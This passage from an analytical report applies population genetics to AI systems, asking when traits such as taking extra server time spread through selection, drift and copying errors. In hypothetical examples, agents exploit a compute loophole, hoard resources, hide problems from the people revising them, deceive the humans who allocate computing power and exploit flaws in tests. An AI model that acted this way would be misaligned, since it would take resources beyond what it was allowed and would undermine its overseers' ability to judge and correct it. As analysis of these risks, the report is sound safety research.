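The number of offspring cancels out, leaving a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the environment's probabilities with those of the lineage's coin. The same quantity is the growth a gambler loses by betting on the wrong probabilities.

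| f | Growth factor if a succeeds | Growth factor if b succeeds | Average factor | Growth rate | Growth regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.08 | 0.061 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.16 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.32 | −0.071 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.40 | Extinction | Infinite |

Suppose the population contains only the lineages with f = 0.5 and f = 0.6, neither of which is optimal. The selection coefficient between them is 0.061, the difference in their regrets. The log-odds of the 0.6 lineage go up by 0.18 whenever a succeeds and down by 0.22 whenever b does, so they fluctuate but rise on average. A bound that Lo and Zhao prove for such random walks implies that the 0.6 lineage takes between 151 and 155 generations on average to go from 1% of the population to 99%. The standard deviation is about 38 generations.

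How fast that is depends on how long a generation lasts. If a generation is the six months between model releases, the takeover lasts about 75 years, and the world will have changed long before it is complete. If a generation is the day between decisions about which agents to keep running, the takeover lasts about five months.

The advantage also has to last that long. Lo and Zhao consider lineages that learn, closing a fixed fraction of the gap between their behaviour and a better one each generation. Suppose the 0.5 lineage closes a tenth of its remaining distance from 0.6 each generation. The 0.6 lineage's advantage then fades so quickly that the lineage grows, on average, from 1% of the population to only about 1.7%. The better behaviour still spreads, but almost entirely through imitation rather than through the growth of the lineage that had it first.

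### Why the most offspring is not enough

The lineage with f = 1 has the most expected offspring, 1.4 per member, so its policy would be optimal if expected offspring were the reward. But the first success of b wipes the lineage out, and there is a 97% chance that this happens within ten generations.

After 20 generations, the expected number of descendants per founder is 837, but this average combines a 0.08% chance of about a million descendants with a 99.92% chance of none. The lineage with f = 0.9 is a less extreme case. It also has more expected offspring than the lineage with f = 0.7, but it shrinks by about 7% per generation in the long run.

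Brennan and Lo simulated a similar case, in which animals nest either in a valley, which suits sunny generations, or on a plateau, which suits rainy ones. 75% of generations are sunny, and successful nests produce three offspring. The simulation started with five lineages of ten members each. After 13 generations without rain, the lineage that always chose the valley had almost 16 million members, or 99.8% of the population. It rained in the next generation, and that whole lineage died. By generation 25, the lineage that chose the valley three times in four had 174 million members.

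So maximising expected offspring is neither necessary nor sufficient for success, because everyone faces the same weather. Brennan and Lo also consider individuals whose risks are independent, as if each nest had its own weather. Every generation of a large lineage then has some lucky members, and the lineage that always picks option a grows fastest, by 40% per generation in the example above.

AI lineages probably face a mixture of the two kinds of risk, but shared risks look unusually important. In their paper on humans and AI, Lo and Zhao note that the instances of a lineage have the same weights and often the same infrastructure, so one fault can hit them all. If every instance of an agent gets cheap server time through the same loophole, they may all disappear when someone closes it. A lineage in which only some instances rely on the loophole would grow more slowly until then but survive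 the closure.

Autzen and Okasha (2022) point out in *On geometric mean fitness* that long-run growth rates predict the eventual winner in a very large population, but may be poor predictors for a small population or the near future. In a small population, expected offspring can mislead even over a single generation. Suppose there are only two instances. The first always leaves two copies, and the second leaves five or none with equal probability. The second has more expected copies, 2.5 against 2, but the first's share of the next generation will be either 100% or 29%, which averages 64%. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* shows more generally that the trait we should expect to become more common can be the one whose bearers have the fewest expected offspring.

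Although selection can start among systems that act at random, competence is still an advantage. Brennan and Lo define intelligence as behaviour that is correlated with reproductive success, and they find that it can spread if it doesn't reduce the number of offspring too much. A lineage that could foresee which action would succeed would double in every generation, a growth rate of 0.69, compared with 0.082 for the best mindless lineage. It would still grow faster than the mindless lineage even if foresight reduced its offspring by 45%.

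### Selection without reproduction

AI systems rarely copy themselves. People and firms start most instances, and it would be odd to call one chatbot session the parent of another. Biologists usually assume that natural selection requires reproduction, so one could object that the theory doesn't apply to them.

Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, dispute that assumption. They are interested in chemistry before the origin of life. They replace heredity, which links parents to offspring, with "memory", the stability over time of a population's mix of types. Reproduction is one source of memory but not the only one.

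Their simulation contains two types of unit, A and B, that never reproduce. The surroundings produce both at random, at first making B twice as fast as A. But each A changes the surroundings, making further As more likely. At regular intervals the program wipes out every unit of both types, so no A can be the parent of a later one. When only the As had this effect and resources were unlimited, they made up 83% of the population after two wipe-outs. When the Bs had the same effect at half the strength and resources were limited, the As needed more than a dozen wipe-outs to reach a similar share.

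A company could produce the same pattern by shutting down every instance of its two assistants each night and starting new ones each morning in proportion to the previous day's sales. No instance would have offspring, but the better-selling assistant would still displace the other. This is still close to ordinary copying, because the new instances run on the same stored weights as the old ones. In a case further from copying, several firms would each train an agent from scratch to use a lot of computing power, because earlier agents of that kind had sold well. These agents would not form a lineage, but their kind would become more common.

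In *From episodes to populations*, Adler (2026) discusses patterns that assemble from simple parts. Such a pattern can become common because its instances descend from one another, or because new instances keep forming from scratch and then last. Adler argues that selection acts on the resulting population in the same way in both cases.

Lasting longer is a weaker advantage than causing more of one's kind to appear. Suppose a firm installs 100 copies of each of two programs every month and keeps one kind for ten months and the other for twenty. The numbers settle at 1,000 and 2,000. The longer-lasting program's share stops at two-thirds because the copies in use don't affect how many the firm installs next. Papale and colleagues also gave the Bs twice the lifetime of the As. When the As were twice as good as the Bs at changing their surroundings, the two types ended up about equally common.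 The As took over only when the researchers doubled that ability again.

If nobody installs new copies, the more durable program will eventually make up nearly all of the copies that remain, but there will be few of them. For example, if each program starts with 1,000 copies, and users keep 99% of one and 98% of the other each month, the first program reaches a 99% share after about 38 years, when only about ten of its copies remain.

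Philosophers disagree about whether to call this natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers selection without reproduction "a pale analogue" of the Darwinian process, but *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, which quotes him, resists that verdict. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* describes the practical worry behind the dispute, that without new variants, selection can only sort the existing variety and gradually use it up. The simulation by Papale and colleagues has this limitation because no new types appear in it. But sorting is enough to change which kind of AI system is in the majority. New variants matter for the separate prediction that systems will keep getting better at acquiring resources.

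Even a single system can accumulate features, given a supply of new variants. Arthur gives three conditions for this: the system's features vary, some states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. He illustrates the process with a lock of 23 letter wheels. At one random guess per second, finding a particular phrase would take around 10²⁵ years, but about ten minutes if each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter.

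A firm that runs one model and keeps revising it could meet these conditions. The firm quickly replaces revisions that cause trouble and leaves the others alone, so the model may accumulate features that make people less likely to change it. Some of those features will be good, such as reliability, but others might only hide problems from the people revising it.

### How much competence is left?

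Selection requires at least that someone or something copies, keeps or expands the system at some rate. To increase its share, the system also needs a higher rate than its rivals. The first requirement rules out nearly every possible program. Harris points out that almost all programs that would fit on a large disk would crash or loop forever, and in his model a program that can never produce a successor has a fitness of zero. Any AI product that people currently pay for has met the first requirement.

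How much skill a system needs depends on who does the copying. When a firm's engineers copy the weights, rent the servers and fix the crashes, the model does none of that work and only has to be worth running. A model that had to pay for its own servers would need far more skill, though still not an optimal policy. The heavy users at the start of this section needed even less, because they only had to take their extra hours without deterring the people who decided how many instances to run.

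The selection argument assumes less about each system than the planning argument does, and more about the population and its history.

| | Optimality theorems | Retargetability results | Selection arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The reward function of one agent | The parameter of one decision procedure | The systems in a real population |
| Competence | Optimal choices, or very nearly | Choices that the parameter can redirect | Enough for someone or something to copy, keep or expand the system |
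| Goals | A reward function | None needed | None needed |
| Source of the tendency | More options on one side | More outcomes on one side | A trait that goes with faster growth |
| What must last | Nothing beyond the agent's own plan | Nothing | The trait, and its advantage, for many generations |
| Role of chance | None in the count of reward functions | None in the count of parameters | Can outweigh a small advantage |
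| Conclusion | Most reward functions favour keeping options open | Most parameter settings favour the larger set of outcomes | The faster-growing kind gains share |
| Missing step to resource acquisition | Real goals must resemble the ones counted | Real parameters must resemble the ones counted | Taking resources must raise the growth rate |

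## How small an advantage can outlast chance?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that differ only in their prompts, and someone writes a new prompt with a 1% advantage. On average, each copy of it leaves 1.01 copies for the next day, while each copy of the other prompts leaves 1.00. About 98 in every 100 such prompts eventually disappear, although their share would climb steadily under the growth equations of the last section. A new prompt starts as a single copy, which can only leave a whole number of copies, and the prompt is lost if that number is zero.

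### The odds for a single copy

The standard model of drift keeps the population at N copies. Each copy in the next generation has a parent drawn at random from the current one, and the better version is slightly more likely to be drawn. If two versions each have half the population, chance typically moves their shares by about 11 percentage points per generation when N is 20, and by 1.6 points when N is 1,000. An advantage of *s* = 0.01 moves them by only 0.25 points, but always in the same direction. Without any advantage the expected share never changes, but, as *Structural Drift* explains, random sampling still changes the actual share until one version makes up the whole population.

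The probability that a variant ends up with the whole population is its fixation probability. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a general formula for it. If a variant has a share p, selection changes p by an average of M = *s*p(1 − p) per generation, and drift adds a variance of V = p(1 − p)/N. Let u(p) be the fixation probability. Its average value can't change from one generation to the next, because it already takes account of everything that might happen later. For small changes in p, this means that

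M u′(p) + (V/2) u″(p) = 0

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, which leaves u″ = −2N*s* u′. A variant with no copies can't win and a variant with all the copies already has, so u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. For one new copy, p is 1/N, and the solution is

u = (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2N*s*))

Kimura's version has a 4 instead of the 2 in the denominator because he was writing about organisms that carry two copies of each gene. But he noted that the method also covers asexual organisms.

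The formula assumes that *s* is small and constant, that N is constant, that descendants inherit the variant exactly, and that each copy's luck is independent of the others'. *The fixation probability of beneficial mutations* (Patwa and Wahl, 2008) reviews later work that relaxes some of the early assumptions. The table gives the formula's results for a single new copy.

| N | No advantage | *s* = 0.001 | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1 |
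|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.23% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.20% | 2.0% | 18% |

In a population of 1,000 copies, a 1% advantage makes a new variant about twenty times as likely to take over as a variant with no advantage. In a population of 20, the same advantage raises the chance only from 5% to 6%.

In large populations the chance settles at about 2*s*, however large N becomes. J. B. S. Haldane found this rule in 1927, and Otto and Whitlock (1997), in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*, repeat his derivation. A copy's line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent random events) with a mean of 1 + *s*, the chance of survival P satisfies

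1 − P = e^(−(1 + *s*)P)

For small *s*, the solution is close to 2*s*.

Most losses come early. With *s* = 0.01, 36% of new variants vanish in the first generation, 72% within five and 83% within ten. A variant with no advantage has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, so the advantage makes almost no difference then.

If people try fifty prompts like this one separately, they can expect one success on average, but there is a 37% chance that all fifty fail. They would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. The same arithmetic applies to a single prompt that starts with fifty or 150 copies, as long as the copies succeed or fail independently. The two copying programs at the start of this report had 1,000 copies each, so it was safe to ignore chance when calculating their growth.

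### When an advantage is effectively neutral

An advantage is effectively neutral if N × *s* is well below 1. The variant's fate is then almost the same as if it had no advantage.

We multiply these two numbers because drift takes a number of generations roughly proportional to N to eliminate one of two equally good versions. If each starts with half the population, this takes about 28 generations on average when N is 20 and about 1,400 when N is 1,000. In 28 generations, an advantage of 0.01 raises the log-odds by 0.28, enough to move a share from 50% to 57%. In 1,400 generations it raises them by 14, so selection decides the outcome long before drift could. Starting from half the population, the better version wins 55% of the time with 20 copies and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000.

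A worse variant can also take over by chance. With 20 copies, a new variant with a 1% disadvantage has a 4.1% chance of doing so, not far below the 5% for a neutral one. With 1,000 copies, its chance is about four in a hundred billion.

Small differences therefore matter in a large population. If a million prompts compete on otherwise equal terms, even an advantage of one part in ten thousand is well outside the neutral range, although a variant with that advantage will almost certainly disappear if it starts as a single copy.

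### How long a winner takes

Once a lineage has several hundred copies, the log-odds rule from the last section describes its growth well. A share of 0.1% corresponds to log-odds of −6.9 and a share of 50% to zero, so growing from 0.1% to 50% takes 6.9/*s* generations.

| | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generations from 0.1% to 50% | 690 | 69 |
| With one training cycle a year | 690 years | 69 years |
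| With one training cycle every three months | 170 years | 17 years |
| With one round of copying a day | 1.9 years | 10 weeks |

(A lone copy that goes on to win usually gets there sooner, because the ones that survive are mostly the ones that had a lucky start.)

A 1% advantage therefore doesn't matter for forecasts about yearly model releases. To reach half the population in ten yearly cycles, a lineage would need an *s* of about 0.69, doubling relative to its rivals every year. But for prompts or agents that people copy every day, a 1% advantage could matter within a couple of years.

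Simulations by Lo and Zhao gave a similar result for slow cycles. In their scenario, people had used penalties to make AI lineages helpful and then removed the penalties. The population took a median of between 600 and 2,200 training cycles to come close to the mixture of behaviours that selection now favoured. At fifty cycles per human generation, that is between 12 and 45 generations.

### Populations that grow or shrink

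Kimura's formula requires a constant population, but the number of AI agents changes. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year.

Otto and Whitlock show that population growth raises a new variant's chance of surviving. If the population grows by a small fraction *r* per generation, a variant with advantage *s* has a chance of about 2(*s* + *r*) instead of 2*s*. If the number of agents grew 4.6-fold in a year and people copied them daily, *r* would be about 0.004, and the chance for a variant with a 1% advantage would rise from 2% to 2.8%. If a generation lasted a year, *r* would be far too large for this approximation. Solving Haldane's equation with an average of 4.6 offspring gives a 99% chance of survival, even for a variant with no advantage.

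But a variant can survive in a growing population without taking it over. A neutral variant may keep a tiny share indefinitely. Growth reduces the number of good variants lost to chance, but a variant still needs an advantage to go from rare to common, and that takes as long as it would without growth.

The reverse happens when the population shrinks. If it shrinks by more than *s* per generation, even the better variant declines in absolute numbers, and its chance of lasting is zero under Otto and Whitlock's approximation.

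A variant may also change how many individuals the environment can support, a case analysed in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026). This change matters most while the variant is rare and most likely to be lost by chance. The variant's chance of fixation can rise well above 2*s* if a few copies already make room for many more individuals, and can fall below 2*s* if the variant makes the population smaller.

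This matters for AI systems that take more resources than they need. Suppose a company has enough servers for 100 ordinary agents, and a new kind of agent needs ten times as much server time. As the new kind spreads, the same servers hold fewer agents, which strengthens drift. One of the models that Joshi and colleagues solved fits this case. With *s* = 0.01, the new kind has a 1.4% chance of taking over, compared with 2.3% for an agent that has the same advantage but needs only the ordinary amount of server time. This difference disappears in much larger populations, where drift is weak even when the new kind is in the majority.

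### Shocks that hit every copy at once

Kimura's formula treats each copy's luck as independent. In a lineage of n copies, independent luck changes the growth factor by about 1/√n per generation, or 10% for 100 copies and 0.1% for a million. But some shocks, like the closing of the loophole in the last section, hit every copy of an AI model at once. Lo and Zhao give the example of the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at the same time on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, in September 2026. Independent luck would change the growth of such a group by about 1% per generation, but a single shared fault could stop all of the agents.

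Shared shocks don't average out as a lineage grows, so its advantage can outweigh them only over many generations. Suppose a lineage has a mean advantage of 0.01 per generation, and shared shocks change its log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.1 per generation. After t generations, the advantage has added 0.01t to the log-odds, and the typical size of the accumulated shocks is 0.1√t. These are equal after 100 generations, when the better lineage still has about a one in six chance of having a smaller share than it started with. After 400 generations, the chance is about 2%. Those 400 generations take just over a year with daily copying and four centuries with yearly training.

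Danino and Shnerb (2017), in *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment*, combine shared shocks with ordinary drift. If σ is the standard deviation of the shocks per generation and g is σ²/2, the number of copies that a lineage needs before its advantage outweighs chance is roughly

n = (e^(g/*s*) − 1) / g

Without shocks, this size is 1/*s* copies, at which the advantage adds one copy per generation. In their model, copies replace each other one at a time. This produces more drift per generation, so a single copy's chance of lasting without shocks is about *s* instead of 2*s*. The next table applies their formulas to *s* = 0.01 and a population of one million.

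| σ | Copies needed | Chance for one neutral copy | Chance for one copy with *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0001% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 130 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 2,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 million | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The better variant's chance hardly changes, but the neutral variant's rises by a factor of thousands. Shared shocks multiply a lineage's size instead of adding or removing a few copies, so a run of good luck can take it from one copy to a million in relatively few steps. With the largest shocks in the table, a 1% advantage only about doubles a newcomer's chance. One lineage's dominance in a market like that would be weak evidence that it had any lasting advantage.

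Kimura had already found that a variant with an advantage on average can disappear from even an enormous population if the variance of the advantage is more than twice its mean. If the mean is a tenth of the variance, a variant with a 1% share has only about a 3% chance of taking over. Kimura used the ordinary average of the advantage, not the average change in the logarithm, so his result partly reflects the difference between having the most expected offspring and having the highest long-run growth rate.

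### Erratic systems and erratic lineages

A lineage of AI systems can grow steadily even if its members behave erratically. Suppose each instance of an agent gets one task per generation, succeeds 55% of the time, and leaves an average of 1.2 copies after a success and 0.8 after a failure. If 10,000 instances succeed or fail independently, the share that succeeds will nearly always be within a percentage point or so of 55%, so the lineage will grow by about 2% per generation.

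Now suppose all the instances get the same task and, because they have the same weights, either all succeed or all fail. Each instance is exactly as reliable as before. But the lineage now grows by 20% in some generations and shrinks by 20% in others, and its long-run growth rate is

0.55 ln 1.2 + 0.45 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.0001

The whole 2% advantage disappears, for the same reason the program with good and bad cycles shrank in the first section. Lo and Zhao find that a lineage whose instances all act together also loses the protection of mixed behaviour.

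A lineage can therefore do well even if its members make quite poor decisions, as long as they make different mistakes at different times. More skill would still help, and so would more varied mistakes.

### What to count as N

N in Kimura's formula is the effective population size, which measures how much drift there is and can be far smaller than the actual number of individuals. So N for AI may be far below the millions of instances that companies run. When the effective and actual sizes differ, Joshi and colleagues give the chance that a favourable variant succeeds in a large population as 2*s* times the effective size divided by the actual size.

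Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each day picks ten, mostly by luck, and replaces the whole population with 100 copies of each. *From Bad to Good*, a simulation study of evolution, uses the number of individuals that leave offspring as an upper bound on the effective size, so the effective size here is at most ten. *Not Quite Lost in Translation*, which concerns errors in making proteins, uses the formula N/(1 + e²), where e is the standard deviation of fitness due to causes that aren't inherited, divided by mean fitness. Here e² is 99, so the formula also gives ten, which means the 1,000 agents undergo roughly as much drift as a population of ten. A new prompt with a 1% advantage would then have a 0.11% chance of taking over, compared with 0.10% for a neutral one.

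I think the best guide to whether a small advantage among AI systems will outlast chance is the number of independent decisions about what to copy. Suppose five base models have equal shares, and a million customers each choose again every month without influencing one another. Chance will move each model's share by about 0.04 percentage points a month, while a 1% advantage moves it by 0.16 points, so selection will be visible almost at once. If five cloud companies instead choose a default model for all their customers, the number of independent decisions is closer to five, even though just as many instances could be running. A model that starts with one company and has a 1% advantage then has a 21% chance of displacing the others, compared with 20% if it has no advantage. Real customers fall somewhere between these cases, since they read the same reviews and often follow the same large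 buyers.

N can also differ between traits of the same system. An agent's habit of requesting extra server time might come from its prompt, and thousands of people may write and copy prompts separately. If it comes from the base model's weights instead, only a handful of developers decide whether to pass it on, even if millions of instances have it.

Luck also matters a lot at the start when there are few base models. Suppose that one in ten training runs would produce a model that tends to take extra resources, and that developers release five models. The chance that none of the five has the tendency is 59%, and selection then can't favor it until retraining or fine-tuning introduces it. If one of the five has it, the tendency starts in a fifth of the models instead of a tenth. And if that model becomes popular because it is good at programming, people will copy the tendency millions of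 times even if it doesn't contribute to the model's growth.

The size of a population can change which system has the advantage. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models play a game in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute some to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everyone risked losing the units they had kept. The researchers then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to copy others that earned more.

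In a population of six, which is a single group, Qwen3-235B did best. It tended to contribute less than its partners, so it earned more than they did even when its low contributions made the group fail. In a population of 30, where agents also compare themselves with members of other groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when the risk was moderate or high. It nearly always contributed exactly its fair share. The advantage switched from Qwen to Gemini in a population of only seven or eight. But these winners were not stable when selection was weak, meaning that differences in earnings had little effect on whom agents copied.

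## When do copying errors and redesign cancel an advantage?

Suppose the new prompt from the last section survives its risky early days, and several hundred agents now run on it. Each copy still leaves an average of 1.01 copies for the next day, while each copy of the other prompts leaves 1.00. But people often edit prompts when they copy them, and 2% of the new copies lose the sentence that gave the prompt its advantage. Each copy with the sentence therefore leaves an average of only about 0.99 copies that still have it. The sentence slowly disappears, even though agents that have it leave more copies on average than agents that don't.

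This loss belongs to the second term of the Price equation, the average change between ancestor and descendant. *Price's equation made clear* calls this term transmission and includes in it every change that selection doesn't cause.

### How faithful copying has to be

Let Q be the copying fidelity, the probability that a descendant keeps the trait. Suppose that systems with the trait leave 1 + *s* copies for every copy that their rivals leave, and that nothing ever restores the trait once it is lost. The trait then holds its place only if

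Q(1 + *s*) > 1

An advantage of *s* = 0.01 needs a fidelity above about 99%, while *s* = 0.5 needs only about 67%. (Here *s* measures extra copies instead of a difference in logarithms. The two are nearly equal for small advantages, but 1.5 copies against 1 is a difference in growth rates of 0.41.)

Even above this threshold, the trait doesn't take over completely, because copying errors keep producing systems without it. When the trait's share is p, selection raises the share in proportion to (1 − p)*s*, and errors lower it in proportion to (1 + *s*)(1 − Q). The two balance at

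p = (Q(1 + *s*) − 1) / *s*

| Copying fidelity | Final share, *s* = 0.01 | Final share, *s* = 0.1 | Final share, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 99% | Lost | 89% | 97% |
| 95% | Lost | 45% | 85% |
| 90% | Lost | Lost | 70% |
| 70% | Lost | Lost | 10% |

In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) give a more general rule for when both types suffer from errors. They multiply each type's fitness by the fraction of its offspring that are faithful copies, and the fitter type survives only if its product is larger. The products are equal at the error threshold. Crossing this threshold is different from extinction because the population can keep growing after it loses its fittest type. In the prompt example, the number of agents could rise every day while the useful sentence disappeared.

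The threshold is sharp only if lost traits never come back. If one in a thousand copies of prompts without the useful sentence gains it, perhaps because somebody thinks of it again, the share of prompts with the sentence settles at about 8%. That share would be about 5% if the sentence gave no advantage, so selection still has a small effect.

### Eigen's model and the survival of the flattest

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen studied the balance between copying errors and selection in genomes with many positions. In the simplest version of his model, one "master" sequence is fitter than all the others, which are equally fit. If copying gets each position right with probability q, it gets all L positions right with probability q^L. The master sequence survives if q^L × (1 + s) is above 1, where s is its fitness advantage, and this limits how long it can be. With one error per thousand positions,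 a sequence with a 50% advantage can have about 400 positions, but one with a 1% advantage can have only nine.

Eigen and Peter Schuster later called this population a quasispecies, meaning the best sequence together with the variants that copying errors keep producing. Near the error threshold, the best sequence may be a tiny minority of the population.

The same calculation applies to a trait that depends on several parts of a prompt. If each round of copying spoils each sentence 1% of the time, a trait that depends on one sentence needs an advantage of about 1% to last. A trait that depends on ten sentences survives each round only about 90% of the time, so it needs an advantage of about 11%. At a given error rate, an elaborate strategy for gaining resources would therefore need a much larger advantage than a crude one to persist.

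Real variants usually differ in fitness. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that whether an error threshold exists, and where it falls, depends on how fitness varies between sequences. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* still finds a threshold in a model where many variants can't reproduce.

Copying errors can also determine which of two successful types wins. Suppose one type has a fitness of 1.5, but copying errors break it so easily that 40% of its offspring fail. Another has a fitness of 1.0 and loses only 5%. The first leaves 0.90 working offspring and the second leaves 0.95, so the slower type wins. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest because, if fitness is pictured as height on a landscape, a type on a low, broad hill can displace one on a high, narrow peak.

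Claus Wilke and colleagues tested the idea in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). Their organisms were self-replicating programs that, according to Caltech, competed for processor time. From each of 40 ancestors, the researchers evolved two populations in the same environment, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that evolved at the lower rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the rate was high enough.

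In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions with randomly varied starting conditions. The slower programs still won at high mutation rates in all but one pair, which showed no clear pattern. But they gained the advantage at an average of about 2.0 mutations per genome per round of copying, compared with 1.4 in the original study. Most RNA viruses have about one mutation per genome or fewer per round, so Comas and colleagues warn against applying the result to natural viruses.

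Researchers have observed this effect in a real virus. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. One grew faster, but a typical harmful mutation reduced its fitness about seven times as much as the other's. The faster population won under ordinary conditions, but the slower one won when the researchers added a mutation-causing chemical at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. *The Fittest versus the Flattest* (Codoñer, Darós and colleagues, 2006) found a similar reversal between two viroids, which are very small infectious agents of plants.

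According to a formula in Harris, when mutations alter many characteristics at once, a population on a broad peak can outgrow one on a higher but narrower peak. With ten characteristics and typical mutations a tenth as wide as the narrow peak, the growth factor of the population there is 61% of the value at the summit. On a peak twice as broad, the same mutations leave it at 78%, so the population on the broad peak grows faster unless the narrow peak is at least 28% higher.

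All of this is consistent with natural selection. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) shows, in a simple model, that the error threshold is the point at which the selection coefficient between the two types reaches zero. The sturdier type has the higher growth rate once failed offspring are excluded. Similarly, an AI agent that still works tolerably after almost any customer has modified it could outgrow a better agent that works only with its original settings.

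### Exact copies and deliberate changes

A computer can copy a model's weights without error, so every copy should keep the traits that the weights produce, and copying should not cancel even a tiny advantage. Traits are more likely to change when someone fine-tunes the model, rewrites its prompt or trains a replacement.

The outcome depends on how much exact copying happens between changes. Suppose many firms run their own versions of a model that has a 1% daily advantage, and each major revision has a 50% chance of removing the advantage. If the firms revise every hundred days, the versions with the advantage grow 2.7-fold relative to their rivals between revisions, then half of them lose it, for a net gain of 35%. If the firms revise weekly, the gain between revisions is only 7%, and the advantage soon disappears. The break-even interval is about 70 days. If one developer makes the revisions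 for everybody, each revision either keeps the advantage in every copy or removes it from all of them.

Unlike random errors, edits by people and AI systems usually have a purpose. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems*, which applies the Price equation to collaborative projects, notes that people modify what they inherit in non-random ways, and that several contributors in a row may make changes in the same direction. People who rewrite prompts may well do the same.

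Suppose agents differ in how many extra server hours they take, with a standard deviation of two hours, and each extra hour raises an agent's relative fitness by 1%. Selection then raises the average by 0.01 × 2² = 0.04 hours per generation. If operators rewrite prompts each generation to save money and trim an average of 0.1 hours, the average falls by 0.06 hours per generation, even though selection still favours heavier use. If they instead ask for more thorough work and add 0.1 hours, the average rises by 0.14 hours per generation, and more than two thirds of that increase comes from their edits rather than from selection.

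Researchers can measure such a bias by giving no agent an advantage, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in the neutral condition of their market experiment. If there is a change in the same direction across many such runs, it must come from the rewriting.

### AI systems that design their successors

An AI system that designs its own successor could change far more than a few sentences. Harris represents all the programs that might result as a tree, where each program branches to the successors it might design and each branch has a probability. People decide how much computing power a program's descendants receive, but not which successors the program proposes. Designs never return to an earlier point on the tree, so the population can't settle into a steady balance like Eigen's.

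In this model, a program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. If Z(t) is the total size of that line after t generations, starting from one unit, Harris defines the program's lineage exponent as

g = lim Z(t)^(1/t) as t → ∞

The lineage exponent is a line's long-run average growth factor per generation. Where this average has no limit, upper and lower versions can be used instead. Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.5, its successor 1.2 and all later successors 0.9, while program B and all its successors have 1.1. A's line is well ahead at first, but B's overtakes it after four generations. A's lineage exponent is 0.9 and B's is 1.1.

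A descendant's exponent can easily be lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and one of its grandchildren has 1.25, but that grandchild's share of the population shrinks towards zero. Its line can never exceed a fitness of 1.5, while its sibling's line can approach 2.

Average fitness need not rise in the model. If every program has only one possible successor, and each successor is half as fit as the last, fitness falls towards zero because there are no fitter alternatives to select. Harris considers this odd behaviour for an intelligent designer, but adds that a temporary fall might be a necessary step towards later success.

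He therefore adds a condition called locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only identical copies. Suppose a program with a fitness of 1.5 mostly designs successors with a fitness of 1, but 1% of its successors are locked copies. The locked line grows by half in each generation and makes up most of the population after about a dozen generations. If fitness has an upper limit, locking makes the average fitness approach the highest that any program on the tree can reach. A weaker condition, that every program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, still allows the average to fluctuate forever.

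Locking makes skill at design less important. A lineage whose members nearly always design bad successors can still persist if a few of them leave an exact copy. Without such copies, the lineage's long-run growth depends on how well each generation designs the next, though it only has to design successors better than its rivals do.

Developers could approximate locking by continuing to run old weight files. But a locked copy in Harris's model also keeps its fitness, while customers may abandon an old AI system once a better one appears, even if its file hasn't changed. Harris acknowledges that the tree leaves out merged systems and the partial reuse of earlier ones, both of which could preserve a trait without preserving a whole program.

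### Traits that spread with other traits

As noted in the last section, a tendency to take extra resources can spread just because the systems that have it are good at programming. The selection term of the Price equation includes such gains, but they have a limit. Suppose half of a company's agents are good programmers and leave 1.1 copies each, while the others leave 1.0. Suppose also that 60% of the good programmers hoard server time, but only 40% of the others do. Even if hoarding has no effect on copying, its share rises from 50% towards 60% as the good programmers replace the others, and then stops rising.

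Traits that come from the same weight file stay together for as long as people copy it unchanged, but retraining may separate them.

Harris also models deception as a trait that raises fitness directly. If people decide which systems get computing power, and a system can gain a larger share by deceiving them, then under his locking condition the population moves towards the highest capability and deception it can reach. He suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead. This might still reward systems for exploiting flaws in the tests, but it would not specifically favour deceiving human judges.

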